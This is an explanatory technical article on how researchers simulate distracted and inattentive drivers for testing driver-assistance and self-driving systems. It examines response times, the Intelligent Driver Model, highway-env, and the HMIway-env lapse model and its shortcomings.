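# Simulating driver distraction, inattention and cognitive-load delays in autonomous-driving research

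## What a simulated distracted driver is and what it is used for

A simulated distracted driver is a computer program that steers, accelerates and brakes a virtual car roughly as a person would if their attention were partly elsewhere. Researchers use such programs to train and test driver assistance systems and self-driving cars without putting anyone on a road. The driver model is the part of the program that turns the traffic situation into driving actions. A lapse is a limited period in which the driver model does not respond normally.

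Two cars are travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, about 42 metres apart, when the driver in front brakes hard. The simulated driver behind is on the phone. A programmer can represent this distraction as a lapse in what the driver sees, decides or does. If the lapse is in seeing, the program withholds the new position of the car ahead, so the driver model keeps acting on old information. If it is in deciding, the model has current information but takes longer to choose to brake. If it is in doing, the model has already chosen to brake, but the simulator delays the command for a second or keeps applying the driver's previous action.

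When a simulated driver looks away and then back at the road, it responds to the current gap and can brake harder to make up for lost time. A simulated driver with a one-second action delay instead applies the braking that suited the gap one second earlier, and continues to do so for as long as the delay lasts.

### Distraction, inattention and cognitive load

"On the phone" also covers several different activities. *Different types of mobile phone use while driving*, a study of why drivers use their phones, separates visual, manual and cognitive distraction. Reading a message is visual distraction, because the eyes leave the road. Groping for a phone on the passenger seat is manual distraction. Arguing over a hands-free phone is cognitive distraction, because the driver may be looking straight ahead but thinking about the argument. Texting on a hand-held phone involves all three at once.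 A natural way to simulate reading a message is to remove visual information from the simulated driver, but it is much less obvious how to simulate the argument.

Inattention is a broader term than distraction. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* quotes Regan and colleagues, who define inattention as "insufficient or no attention to activities critical for safe driving" and distraction as the diversion of attention towards a competing activity, which may lead to inattention. A driver reading a text is distracted, while one fighting sleep on an empty road is inattentive but not distracted, because no other activity competes with driving. *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring* also uses drowsiness as its example. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) makes the same distinction in *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026),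 but warns that police reports often use the two terms interchangeably.

Some cases are hard to classify. Both the driver-monitoring survey and the NHTSA coding scheme count daydreaming as distraction, although it is hard to say what the competing activity is. *Understanding attention selection in driving* (Engström, 2011) describes a harder case, in which a truck driver in an intense phone conversation checks the mirror before changing lane and looks back to find the truck running into a queue. The phone call is a distraction, but the driver's eyes were off the queue because of the mirror check, which is part of driving properly.

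Cognitive load is the demand that a task such as conversation places on working memory and deliberate control. Engström notes that researchers mostly use the term for non-visual tasks and usually mean load on working memory in particular.

### Response time, headway and looming

Response time runs from the start of an event to the driver's first relevant action, such as touching the brake. *An affordable tool based on a pedestrian-vehicle collision model* (2021) breaks the process into stages:

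| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Perceiving the hazard and deciding | 0.4 to 0.75 s |
| Moving the foot from accelerator to brake | 0.2 to 0.3 s |
| Lag in the braking system | 0.4 to 0.75 s |

The paper gives a total of about 1.2 to 1.5 seconds in normal conditions. The last stage is the car's brake lag, so the driver accounts for only about 0.6 to 1.05 seconds. Copying a published "reaction time" into a simulator that already models the brakes therefore risks counting that lag twice.

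Other sources give longer times. *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles* (2025) cites Dozza (2013) for a median of 1.38 seconds in daylight and 1.63 seconds at night, with the night-time range reaching 2.88 seconds. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (2014) points out that a driver may put off braking on purpose, so not all of this time is necessarily due to slowness. Drivers who are far from a traffic light when it turns yellow take longer to touch the brake, probably because they can safely wait.

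At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 metres during a one-second delay. Whether that delay causes a collision depends on the time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed. In the motorway scene, the headway is 1.5 seconds. If both drivers brake at 6 metres per second squared, the follower avoids a collision only when the response time is shorter than the headway. With a response time of one second, the follower stops with 14 metres to spare. If the phone adds one second, the follower hits the car in front while closing on it at 12 metres per second, or about 43 km/h. With a three-second headway, the same extra second would reduce the final gap but not cause a collision.

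Time to collision is the gap between two cars divided by their closing speed, or the time until impact if neither speed changes. When the front driver starts to brake, both cars are moving at the same speed, so they would not collide if those speeds held. If the follower does nothing, the time to collision falls to 6.4 seconds after one second of braking and 2.5 seconds after two.

The driver sees looming, the growth of the car's image as it gets closer, rather than any of these quantities directly. The image of a car of width $w$ at distance $d$, closing at speed $u$, widens at roughly $wu/d^2$. For a car 1.8 metres wide, that comes to about 0.4 degrees per second after one second of braking and 1.4 degrees per second after two. A driver who looks up late therefore gets a much stronger cue than one who was watching from the start. A model that adds a constant to every driver's response time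 leaves out this difference.

Researchers do not always measure these quantities the same way. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has tried to standardize the definitions with a recommended practice, J2944. It defines more than 80 driving terms, including gap, headway and time to collision, according to an announcement on CPS-VO, a research community's website.

### Simulators, and the drivers inside them

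The word "simulator" is confusing because it refers both to rigs with a human driver and to software without one. In a driving simulator, a real person drives through a virtual scene. The rig may be a desktop screen with a game wheel or a complete car body on a moving platform, but both measure human response times.

Every driver in a traffic simulator is software. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and lists SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA as popular platforms. These typically move the vehicles around the car under test by simple rules or by replaying recorded trajectories. Replay is limited because a replayed car follows its recorded path whatever the car under test does.

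A reinforcement-learning environment is a simulation that a learning program can act in, over and over, to find out what works. A common one for motorway driving is highway-env, which the Farama Foundation, a non-profit, maintains. Its default set-up, in the Farama Foundation's documentation, is a four-lane road with 50 other vehicles and runs of 40 seconds. It serves well to explain the vocabulary:

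- The state is the traffic situation at a given moment, such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars.
- An action is what the driver chooses, for instance to go faster or to change lane.
- A time step is the interval from one choice to the next.
- The reward is a number that scores each step. In the Farama Foundation's newer settings a collision scores −1, driving at full speed scores 0.4 and keeping to the right-most lane scores 0.1.
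- The policy is the learned rule that maps what the driver observes to what the driver does.

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$, where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The policy resembles a person only to the extent that the rewards, or the data behind them, favor human-like behavior.

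According to the documentation of EnvPool, a library that includes a version of highway-env, the physics updates 15 times a second by default, but the driver acts only once a second. At 30 metres per second, the car travels 30 metres between decisions. Even a fully attentive driver may therefore wait most of a second before responding to a braking car, and a lapse simulated by skipping decisions can only last a whole number of seconds.

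The other cars in highway-env follow a fixed formula, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. Its inputs are the car's own speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car ahead and the closing speed $\Delta v$. Its output is an acceleration, negative when the car brakes:

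$$\dot v = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration, $b$ a comfortable braking rate, $s_0$ the gap in standing traffic and $T$ the preferred time headway. The car speeds up on an open road and brakes as the actual gap shrinks towards or below the desired gap $s^*$. It changes lanes according to a separate rule, MOBIL, as the Farama Foundation explains.

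$T$ is a following distance expressed in seconds, not a response time. Some older car-following models included a reaction time, so the acceleration at one moment depended on the traffic a moment earlier. In the IDM, the acceleration changes the instant the gap does, and Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free. This is convenient for studying congestion, but it makes the standard simulated driver permanently attentive, so researchers studying distraction have to add every lapse themselves. Rahmani and colleagues argue more broadly that rules of this kind capture traffic in the aggregate but reproduce the differences between individual drivers poorly.

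### What researchers use simulated drivers for

Simulated drivers do three jobs, and unrealistic lapses do different damage in each.

One use of a simulated distracted driver is to stand in for the person an assistance system must help. In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) built HMIway-env, an extension of highway-env in which the driver is sometimes distracted and the car's software learns when to sound an alert. If the simulated lapses last longer than real ones, the software may learn to interrupt people who were about to look up anyway.

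Simulated drivers also make up the traffic around a self-driving car in simulation. In this use, the more likely mistake is to simulate too little distraction. For example, a car trained only among drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) has never encountered a driver behind it who brakes late because of a text message.

The remaining use of a simulated driver is to set the standard for judging an automated car. Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, does this with ReD ("reference driver"), a model of a careful and competent human (Waymo, 2026). Such a model should not include distraction, because if it responded more slowly than real attentive drivers, the automated car would look better than it is.

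The most obvious reason to simulate distracted drivers instead of using real people is safety. Researchers cannot ethically ask a volunteer to text at 100 km/h while the car in front brakes hard, and other people on the road have not agreed to the risk. Putting volunteers in a driving simulator removes the danger, but each participant still takes time and money, and after one surprise braking event will probably expect another. Learning programs can also need a very large number of trials. A hundred thousand highway-env runs of 40 seconds each would amount to 46 days of non-stop driving.

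Simulated drivers also help where real driving data is limited. DeCastro and colleagues note that large driving datasets often lack any direct measure of drivers' traits or of how they like to receive help, and that most ordinary trips reveal little about how drivers differ. In a simulation, the researcher programs the distraction, and so knows exactly when it occurs and can rerun the same braking event without the phone. The drawback is that the researcher also programs how the driver responds to the phone.

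### How many people distraction kills

Crashes involving a distracted driver killed 3,208 people in the United States in 2024, according to NHTSA. That is 8% of all road deaths, the same share as in each of the previous four years. Crashes involving phone use accounted for 437 of the deaths. The agency estimates that distracted-driving crashes injured another 315,167 people.

These counts come from police reports, and NHTSA lists reasons to think they are too low. Surviving drivers have little incentive to admit to texting, and police cannot question drivers who died. Some states' report forms have no field for distraction, and a crash is not counted if its report contains no information about distraction. NHTSA also acknowledges that some states may overreport. A separate NHTSA estimate for 2019, which drew on a naturalistic study (recordings of ordinary drivers in instrumented cars), attributed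 10,546 deaths to crashes involving distraction, roughly three times the police-based figure for any recent year.

Phone use can now be checked more directly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, matched nearly 17,000 police-reported crashes with data from safe-driving apps on the drivers' phones. According to its *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026), drivers were using their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7% of single-vehicle and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1%. The institute estimates that police reports undercount phone use by a factor of at least 7. The app-based figures include any unlocked screen, even one showing a map, but the gap is nearly as wide for calls and phone handling alone.

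Multiplying the 437 deaths by seven would be a mistake because the matched crashes were of all kinds, the drivers had chosen to install a safe-driving app, and the researchers could not tell whether the phone caused the crash or whether the phone user was at fault. Some crashes would also coincide with distraction by chance, since drivers spend about half their driving time on some distracting activity, according to the European Commission's *New report from the European Road Safety Observatory* (2024).

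Neither source gives durations, which is a more awkward gap for someone programming a simulated driver. A police code may record that the driver was texting, and an app may record that the screen was unlocked, but IIHS could not tell how long drivers had looked at the screen, or whether they had looked at all.

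## Repeating the last action during a lapse: the HMIway-env model

Researchers at the Toyota Research Institute got round the missing durations by drawing them at random. Their HMIway-env flips a driver between attentive and distracted many times a minute. While the driver is distracted, the car keeps receiving the last command that the driver gave when attentive. Gopinath, DeCastro and colleagues, in *HMIway-env*, a workshop paper from 2022, describe the mechanism, and DeCastro and colleagues used it in the same year to train personalised alerts. (HMI stands for human-machine interface, meaning the displays and sounds a car uses to communicate with its driver.)

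### What happens in one time step

The driver has highway-env's five actions: speed up, slow down, keep speed, move left and move right. The alert system can either alert the driver or stay silent. DeCastro and colleagues run the simulation at five steps a second, and at each step the program makes three updates in the following order.

1. It registers any alert. An alert sets the driver's acceptance state, $i_t$, to 1 and a counter to 0. The counter then goes up by one at every silent step, and after $N$ steps the acceptance state drops back to 0. A new alert restarts the count.
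2. It draws the distraction state, $d_t$, which is 1 for distracted and 0 for attentive.
3. It sends an action to the car.

The second update is a two-state Markov chain, a random process in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. An attentive driver becomes distracted with probability $\beta$, and a distracted driver becomes attentive with probability $\alpha$. An accepted alert shifts both probabilities by an amount $\eta$:

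$$P(d_t=1 \mid d_{t-1}=0) = \max(0,\ \beta - \eta\, i_t)$$

$$P(d_t=0 \mid d_{t-1}=1) = \min(1,\ \alpha + \eta\, i_t)$$

The maximum and minimum only keep the results between 0 and 1. Gopinath and colleagues use $\gamma$ where DeCastro and colleagues use $\eta$. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning.

In the third update, $v_t^H$ is the action the driver has just chosen and $a_t$ is the one the car receives:

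$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{t-1} & \text{if } d_t = 1 \\ v_t^H & \text{if } d_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

A lapse in this model affects only the driver's actions. During a lapse, the driver's policy still receives the current positions and speeds of nearby cars and picks an action, but the program discards that action. When the lapse ends, the policy already has up-to-date information.

The name "acceptance state" is slightly misleading because, in Gopinath and colleagues' equations, every alert sets this state to 1, so no driver ever refuses an alert. Only $\eta$ distinguishes a driver who heeds alerts from one who ignores them. At $\eta = 1$, an alert ends the lapse in the same fifth of a second and prevents another until the $N$ steps are up, whereas at $\eta = 0.01$ it has almost no effect.

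### How long the lapses last

Without alerts, the long-run share of time that the driver spends distracted is

$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and a lapse lasts exactly $k$ steps with probability $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{k-1}$. This is a geometric distribution, with a mean of $1/\alpha$ steps. Attentive spells follow the same pattern with a mean of $1/\beta$. DeCastro and colleagues used a setting with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, and one with the values reversed. At five steps a second they work out as follows:

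| | $\beta=0.8$, $\alpha=0.2$ | $\beta=0.2$, $\alpha=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time distracted | 80% | 20% |
| Average lapse | 1 s | 0.25 s |
| Average attentive spell | 0.25 s | 1 s |
| Lapses longer than 1 s | 33% | 0.03% |
| Lapses longer than 2 s | 11% | about 1 in 10 million |

Both drivers have 48 lapses a minute. The mildly distracted driver has a lapse of more than a second about once an hour, so its lapses are hardly ever long enough to resemble reading a text message. The heavily distracted driver does have lapses that long, but its most common lapse still lasts a single step.

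When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to 1, the chain has no memory. A driver with $\beta = 0.8$ and $\alpha = 0.2$ has an 80% chance of being distracted at the next step whether distracted now or not, so the model is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin five times a second. Both pairs of values that Gopinath and colleagues report for their trained drivers, 0.8 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 0.4, add up to 1. The model also allows smaller values in the same ratio, which would give longer lapses and longer attentive spells for the same share of distracted time. For example, a driver with $\beta = 0.08$ and $\alpha = 0.02$ would still be distracted 80% of the time, but in lapses averaging 10 seconds.

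The road and traffic also don't affect when lapses start or how long they last. The driver is as likely to lapse while merging into a narrow gap as on an empty straight, and brake lights ahead do not shorten a lapse. The looming that would pull a real driver's attention back has no effect on $\alpha$. Gopinath and colleagues cite work by Metz, Schömig and Krüger on how drivers adapt their attention to the demands of driving, but leave that adaptation out of the chain. They also chose the probabilities by hand rather than fitting them to recorded glances at phones.

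The attentive spells are also strange. The heavily distracted driver's average 0.25 seconds, less than a person typically needs to perceive a hazard and decide what to do, yet this driver can take in the traffic, choose the best action available under its policy and carry it out in one step. It makes a fresh decision once a second on average, as often as a fully attentive driver in highway-env's default set-up. The irregular gaps between decisions matter, but "distracted 80% of the time" makes the impairment sound much worse than it is.

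### What repeating an action does to the car

Whether repetition represents distraction fairly depends on what is repeated. According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* documentation, the five actions change a target lane and a target speed, and automatic controllers, not the actions themselves, do the steering and accelerating. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.common.abstract* shows that the program applies the chosen action once per decision but runs the controllers at every physics update, so they keep working during a lapse.

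Repeating "keep speed" is therefore harmless on an open road. For as long as the lapse lasts, the car holds its speed and stays centred in its lane, even through bends, because the lapse does not affect the steering controller. The simulated driver is in effect texting in a car with lane-centring and basic cruise control that does not respond to the car in front. Such a driver can believably run into a braking car, but repeating "keep speed" cannot make the car drift out of its lane, which is another obvious risk of reading at the wheel.

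"Move left" is awkward to repeat because, in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*, each command shifts the target lane one to the left of the current target, not of the lane the car is in. Two commands therefore request two lane changes. The only limit is in the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.road.lane*, which lets a lane become the target only if its centre is within two lane widths of the car, or 8 metres by default.

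When a heavily distracted driver in the right-hand lane of a four-lane road decides to move one lane left, there is an 80% chance that the next step is distracted. If it is, the program repeats the command a fifth of a second later, when the car has barely begun to move over, and the target becomes the third lane from the right. The leftmost lane is still out of reach, but the controller steers hard enough to move the car a full lane's width in under a second at 25 metres per second, and the next repeat can then make the leftmost lane the target. On average, $\beta/\alpha = 4$ repeats follow each of this driver's commands. With the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reversed, the average is 0.25. Once the target is the edge lane, further repeats do nothing.

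A driver who glances at a phone halfway through a lane change might finish it badly, straighten up too late or stop between lanes, but would not then start a second lane change, as the simulated driver can.

Repeating "speed up" is easier to defend, since a distracted driver's foot may well stay on the accelerator. The default target speeds are 20, 25 and 30 metres per second. From 20, one command sets the target to 25. For each later command, the Farama Foundation's code calculates the target from the car's current speed, rounded to the nearest allowed value. Once the car passes 22.5 metres per second, after about 0.4 seconds, a repeat raises the target to 30, where it stays, so a short lapse can raise the target by two steps instead of one. "Slow down" works the same way in reverse and stops at 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h. A lapse therefore makes the driver safer if their last attentive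 decision was to slow down for a queue, because the car keeps slowing while they look at the phone.

All this follows from highway-env's current code. HMIway-env has its own vehicle class, PilotedMDPVehicle, which could conceivably treat a repeated lane change differently, though Gopinath and colleagues describe no such exception. A simple fix would be to substitute "keep speed" for the repeated action, so that the car completes the lane change it had started and stays in the new lane. Another option is highway-env's continuous mode, in which the driver sets the throttle and steering angle directly. Repeating an action there means holding the pedal and wheel still, so the car leaves its lane on a bend, as it might with a distracted driver.

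Gopinath and colleagues penalise lane changes that the driver chooses, $v_t^H$, not those the car receives, $a_t$. A lane change repeated during a lapse is therefore penalised only if the policy happens to be choosing a lane change at that moment, and a chosen lane change is penalised even if the program discards it. They take similar lane-change scores across drivers as a sign that alerts were not making the car swerve about, but the scores cannot establish this because they are based on the driver's choices rather than the car's actions.

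### Conversation and cognitive load

Gopinath and colleagues write that, besides phone use, the model can represent delays in action that come from conversation or high cognitive load. They cite Chan and Singhal's study of the emotional side of cognitive distraction.

The chain is enough if the only aim is to make a driver brake late some of the time. When a car ahead brakes at a random moment, the heavily distracted driver responds at the first attentive step, which comes 0.8 seconds late on average.

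However, the pattern of delays is a poor match for a driver who is talking. One response in five is not late at all, and one in nine is at least two seconds late. Whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, zero is the most likely delay (tied with one step if $\beta = 1$), and longer delays are never more likely than shorter ones. The chain therefore cannot reproduce a conversation that adds, say, 0.3 seconds to every response. A driver deep in an argument over a hands-free phone also normally keeps steering, watching the road and adjusting speed, whereas the simulated driver stops making decisions and may change lanes twice by repeating its last action.

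The model also has no setting for the type of distraction. It treats a text message, a conversation and a difficult mental sum as the same random event, perhaps with different probabilities. So the claim holds only loosely, since HMIway-env produces late actions, which are one possible effect of cognitive load, but does not model cognitive load itself.

### What the alerts achieved

In the workshop paper, one policy controls both the driver and the alert system. Gopinath and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, in a modified version of highway-env's merging scenario. The reward adds up the usual driving terms, such as avoiding collisions and keeping up speed, and three terms for attention:

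- a penalty for every step in which the driver is distracted;
- a reward for staying silent when the driver was attentive at the previous step;
- a reward when an alert coincides with the driver's return from distraction to attention.

The last of these gives the alert system too much credit. For example, a driver with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$ has a 20% chance of becoming attentive at each distracted step without an alert and a 21% chance with one. On average, 20 of every 21 rewards the system receives are for recoveries that would have happened anyway.

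Gopinath and colleagues compared two drivers, both with $\beta = 0.4$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Driver 1 is less cautious and barely heeds alerts ($\eta = 0.1$). Driver 2 is more cautious and heeds them fully ($\eta = 1$). Caution here is a number that inflates the apparent size of surrounding cars, so that they seem closer. The ranges below cover three different rewards for keeping quiet:

| | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
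|---|---|---|
| Distraction score (closer to zero is better) | −316 to −349 | −39 to −98 |
| Shortest time to collision with the car ahead | 0.48 to 0.52 s | 0.19 to 0.26 s |

Driver 2 was distracted far less but, despite being the more cautious driver, came within about a fifth of a second of hitting the car in front. The researchers suggest that a more receptive driver and the alert system are together "likely more confident" in following closely. That may be right, but the two drivers differ in both caution and receptiveness, so the comparison cannot show which caused the close following. Either way, the less distracted driver had a smaller safety margin, which a warning system is meant to protect.

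DeCastro and colleagues tried to personalise the alerts. Their software compresses a driver's behaviour and preferences into a short list of numbers, learned from a simulated population, and uses it to choose an alert policy for that driver. In tests on four driver types, the mean distraction score was −101.2 with personalised alerts, −283.0 with a system designed for an average driver and −470.8 with no alerts. Personalisation therefore appears to remove nearly four-fifths of the distraction seen without alerts.

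### A result that does not fit the equations

One of the four types, whom DeCastro and colleagues call Bart, has $\beta = 0.8$, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.01$. Bart is distracted most of the time and almost deaf to alerts. While an alert is in force, and as long as neither probability reaches its limit, the distracted share becomes

$$\frac{(\beta-\eta)}{(\beta-\eta)+(\alpha+\eta)} = \frac{\beta-\eta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

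With a constant alarm, Bart would be distracted in 79% of steps, compared with 80% without alerts. Yet his distraction score improves from −745 to −123.

If the score is proportional to the time spent distracted, −123 corresponds to a share of about 0.13, which would require an $\eta$ of 0.67 and a permanently active alert. Random variation cannot explain the score either, because over 400 steps it would typically move the share by about two percentage points, not 67.

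The scores without alerts suggest that the score is proportional to distraction. If −745 corresponds to 80% distraction, then 20% should score about −186. If two of the four driver types are set to 80% and two to 20%, the mean should be −466, very close to the reported −470.8. The reported mean with personalised alerts does not fit this proportionality. Bart alone should score about −736, so even if the other three drivers were never distracted, the mean could be no better than −184, but the reported figure is −101.2. The average system's −283.0 is within this limit.

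The workshop paper, if anything, sharpens the discrepancy. Its Driver 1 has an $\eta$ ten times Bart's, and under the equation, alerts can reduce this driver's distracted share from 0.40 to 0.30 at best. The scores range from −316 to −349, a variation of about a tenth, which is well within that limit. The equations therefore seem to fit the results in the workshop paper but not those in the other paper.

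Several explanations are possible. The scores are totals over a run, so a run that ended early, for example in a crash, would contain fewer distracted steps and score better. To explain Bart's score, the run would have to be about one-sixth of the usual length. The program may also have used a different $\eta$ from the published one, or the distraction score may include a bonus for accepted alerts. The table could also contain a mistake. The code would settle the matter, but Toyota Research Institute's announcement, *HMIway-Env* (2022), does not mention releasing it, and the group's later papers do not discuss these scores.

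As published, Bart's result contradicts the model that is supposed to have produced it, so it isn't sound evidence that personalised alerts help drivers who tend to ignore alerts. The same problem affects the headline mean of −101.2.

### Alerts that work because the designers said so

Even if the numbers agreed perfectly, a carmaker could not use them to judge how well alerts work. The equation for Bart's distracted share applies to every driver in the model, so an alert in force reduces the share by $\eta/(\alpha+\beta)$ until one of the limits is reached. The designers choose $\eta$, and doubling it makes alerts twice as effective, while setting it to 1 makes them work every time. An experiment that finds less distraction among drivers who receive alerts is therefore reproducing an assumption built into the model.

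The simulated drivers are idealised in other ways too. They respond to an alert within the same fifth of a second, with no time needed to hear a beep and look up, and the hundredth alert works as well as the first. Gopinath and colleagues raise alert fatigue as a reason to personalise warnings, and list alarm fatigue among the effects that the framework could be extended to cover. In the current model, however, unnecessary alerts reduce the system's reward but don't make drivers less responsive. Apart from a survey in which 500 people judged videos of the simulated driving, the workshop paper involves no real drivers.

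The environment can still test whether a learning algorithm discovers sensible alert timing when drivers respond in a known way, because the designers did not program that timing. The early results are mixed. Gopinath and colleagues noticed that the system often alerted Driver 2 slightly late, especially when driving rewards were falling. It gave Driver 1 fairly few alerts during an early period of distraction, probably because the car was still going fast, and more once the car slowed down. The learned timing seems to favor speed rewards over warning a distracted driver before anything goes wrong. Simulation is an easy way to find such problems in a reward function.

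The environment can also test whether software can distinguish types of driver by watching them drive. Real drivers differ in more ways than the few parameters the designers varied to create these types, and some of those differences may look identical from outside the car.

### Measuring the response, and removing road users

The same group later tested real drivers. In *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference*, Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues (2024) recruited 39 drivers for a motion simulator, a car cabin on a moving platform surrounded by a screen. The analysis included only 27 of them because of motion sickness and technical faults. Participants drove laps with eight traffic lights, four of which turned yellow as the car approached. On some laps a warning appeared, either as stripes across the road or as a yellow circle that seemed to float on the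 windscreen.

Sumner and colleagues measured the effect of a warning by comparing each person's average speed during yellow lights with and without it. They trained software to predict the difference from the way that person drove. They report that using these predictions to choose warnings made drivers less inclined to run yellow lights. However, the software didn't choose the warnings during the experiment. The researchers gave participants warnings in a randomised design and afterwards picked out the laps that happened to match what the software would have chosen. Half the participants were aged 18 to 22 and the other half were over 65.

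The study does not give a value of $\eta$ for HMIway-env, because it concerns impulsiveness at traffic lights and its participants were not deliberately distracted. However, it shows how researchers might obtain one, by distracting people in a simulator, sounding the alert on a random half of occasions, and comparing how soon they look up with and without the alert.

Other work involving the group has changed how the lapse itself is simulated. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, let the driver go on making decisions but leave some road users out of what the driver takes in. Before each run, the simulated driver selects a set $C$ of objects to pay attention to. The value of a set is

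$$\text{VOR}(s, C) = V(s, \pi_C) - |C|$$

where $V(s, \pi_C)$ is how well the driver would actually do by planning as though only those objects existed, and $|C|$ is the number of objects, a charge for mental effort. A bias term then makes some sets likelier than their value warrants. Someone who learned to drive in southern California, to take their example, may tend to overlook ice.

One of their motorway scenes, taken from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, shows how limiting what the driver sees differs from repeating its last action. When the simulated driver could see every vehicle, it went round a slower car ahead. When it could see only that car, it drove almost as well. When it could see only a vehicle behind, it headed straight for its destination and crashed. It crashed because it had made a reasonable plan for a road without the slower car, not because it was repeating an old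 command. This is much closer to the usual account of a driver who "never saw" the other vehicle.

Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 215 drivers with different biases in ten traffic scenes and reliably inferred each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. In a simpler grid world, they also tried inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person wants by assuming that the person sees everything. When the driver overlooked ice, this method produced a poor imitation that sometimes failed to reach the destination. An assistance system built on the same assumption could mistake a driver who has not noticed a hazard, and so needs an alert, for one who does not mind the hazard and needs no alert.

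This test is also circular, since the researchers recovered biases that they had put into the simulated drivers themselves. They name validation on human behaviour as an important next step. Unlike HMIway-env, the method does not let attention change during a run. The driver chooses what to attend to at the start and keeps to it until the end, so a car overlooked at first stays overlooked, however close it gets.

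## Carrying out every action late: fixed and variable response delays

An action queue can slow every response by the same amount, as a phone conversation might, which HMIway-env's random lapses cannot do. The simulated driver still chooses an action at every step, but the car carries out each action a set number of steps later. A 2026 model of drivers taking back control from automation uses this kind of queue.

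### How the queue works

With a delay of $d$ steps, the action that the car carries out at step $t$, written $u_t$, is the one that the driver chose $d$ steps earlier:

$$u_t = a_{t-d}$$

The program does the following:

1. Before the run, it fills the queue with $d$ copies of a harmless action, such as "keep speed".
2. At each step, it lets the driver observe the traffic and choose an action, which joins the back of the queue.
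3. It then takes the action at the front of the queue and sends it to the car.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second with a headway of 1.5 seconds, which makes the gap 37.5 metres. The leader brakes to a stop, and the follower brakes equally hard once its command gets through. Both cars need the same braking distance, so the follower loses only the ground it covers at full speed during the delay. After a delay of $D$ seconds, the final gap in metres is

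$$37.5 - 25D$$

A one-second delay leaves 12.5 metres. Any delay longer than the 1.5-second headway causes a collision, however hard the two cars brake.

$D$ includes any wait before the driver's next decision, so two set-ups that could both be described as "a one-second delay" can give different results if their time steps differ. At highway-env's default of one decision a second, a one-step queue delays each action by one second, but up to another second may pass before the follower first chooses to brake. If the leader can start braking at any moment, the total delay is equally likely to be anything from one to two seconds, and the cars collide in half the runs. At five decisions a second, a five-step queue gives a total delay of 1 to 1.2 seconds, and the cars never collide.

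A one-second lapse can delay the driver's response by less than a one-second queue does. If the lapse starts 0.5 seconds before the leader brakes, the driver responds 0.5 seconds after the braking starts, when the lapse ends. The table assumes that the driver repeats the action "keep speed" during the lapse.

| When the leader brakes | Time lost to a 1 s lapse | Final gap | Time lost to a 1 s queue | Final gap |
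|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the lapse starts | 1 s | 12.5 m | 1 s | 12.5 m |
| Halfway through the lapse | 0.5 s | 25 m | 1 s | 12.5 m |
| After the lapse ends | 0 s | 37.5 m | 1 s | 12.5 m |

The queue also delays everything else the driver does, including steering corrections and speeding up again when the traffic clears.

### Changing the delay during a run

Changing $d$ during a run can make the car repeat or skip actions if the program simply looks up $a_{t-d}$ in a list of all past actions. Suppose the driver takes a call and $d$ rises from 5 steps to 10. The car then repeats the last five actions it carried out, and if one of them was "move left", it may change lanes twice. When the call ends and $d$ drops back to 5, the program skips five actions, so a "move left" among them never happens.

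It is safer to give each action a due time, $t + d_t$, when it joins the queue. Raising the delay then leaves five steps with no action due, and the programmer has to decide what the car does during those steps. Repeating the last action would recreate HMIway-env's lapse, while "keep speed" at least avoids a second lane change.

Lowering the delay causes the opposite problem, because new actions catch up with old ones. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that random delays can also make two actions take effect at the same step. A reasonable rule is to carry out the newest action due and discard any older ones. That works well for pedal and steering positions, where the driver's latest choice replaces the one before, but discarding a one-off "move left" loses the lane change. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes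 a related rule for late observations, in which the learner keeps using one observation until the next in sequence arrives.

### Late actions and late observations

The programmer could instead delay what the driver sees, so that at step $t$ the driver sees the traffic as it was at step $t-d$ and its action takes effect at once. If the delay is fixed and the driver's choice depends only on what it observes, the car behaves just as it would if its actions were delayed. According to *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, the two kinds of delay add up, so half a second of each gives a total delay of one second.

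The results differ when only some of the information is late. An action queue delays the response to everything, whereas a programmer who delays observations can delay information about the car ahead and keep the driver's own speed up to date. Treiber, Kesting and Helbing, in *Delays, Inaccuracies and Anticipation in Microscopic Traffic Models*, criticise an earlier model for doing this because it does not fully implement a reaction time. Delaying only some information may be more realistic for a distracted driver, however, because someone reading a text can still feel their own car slow down.

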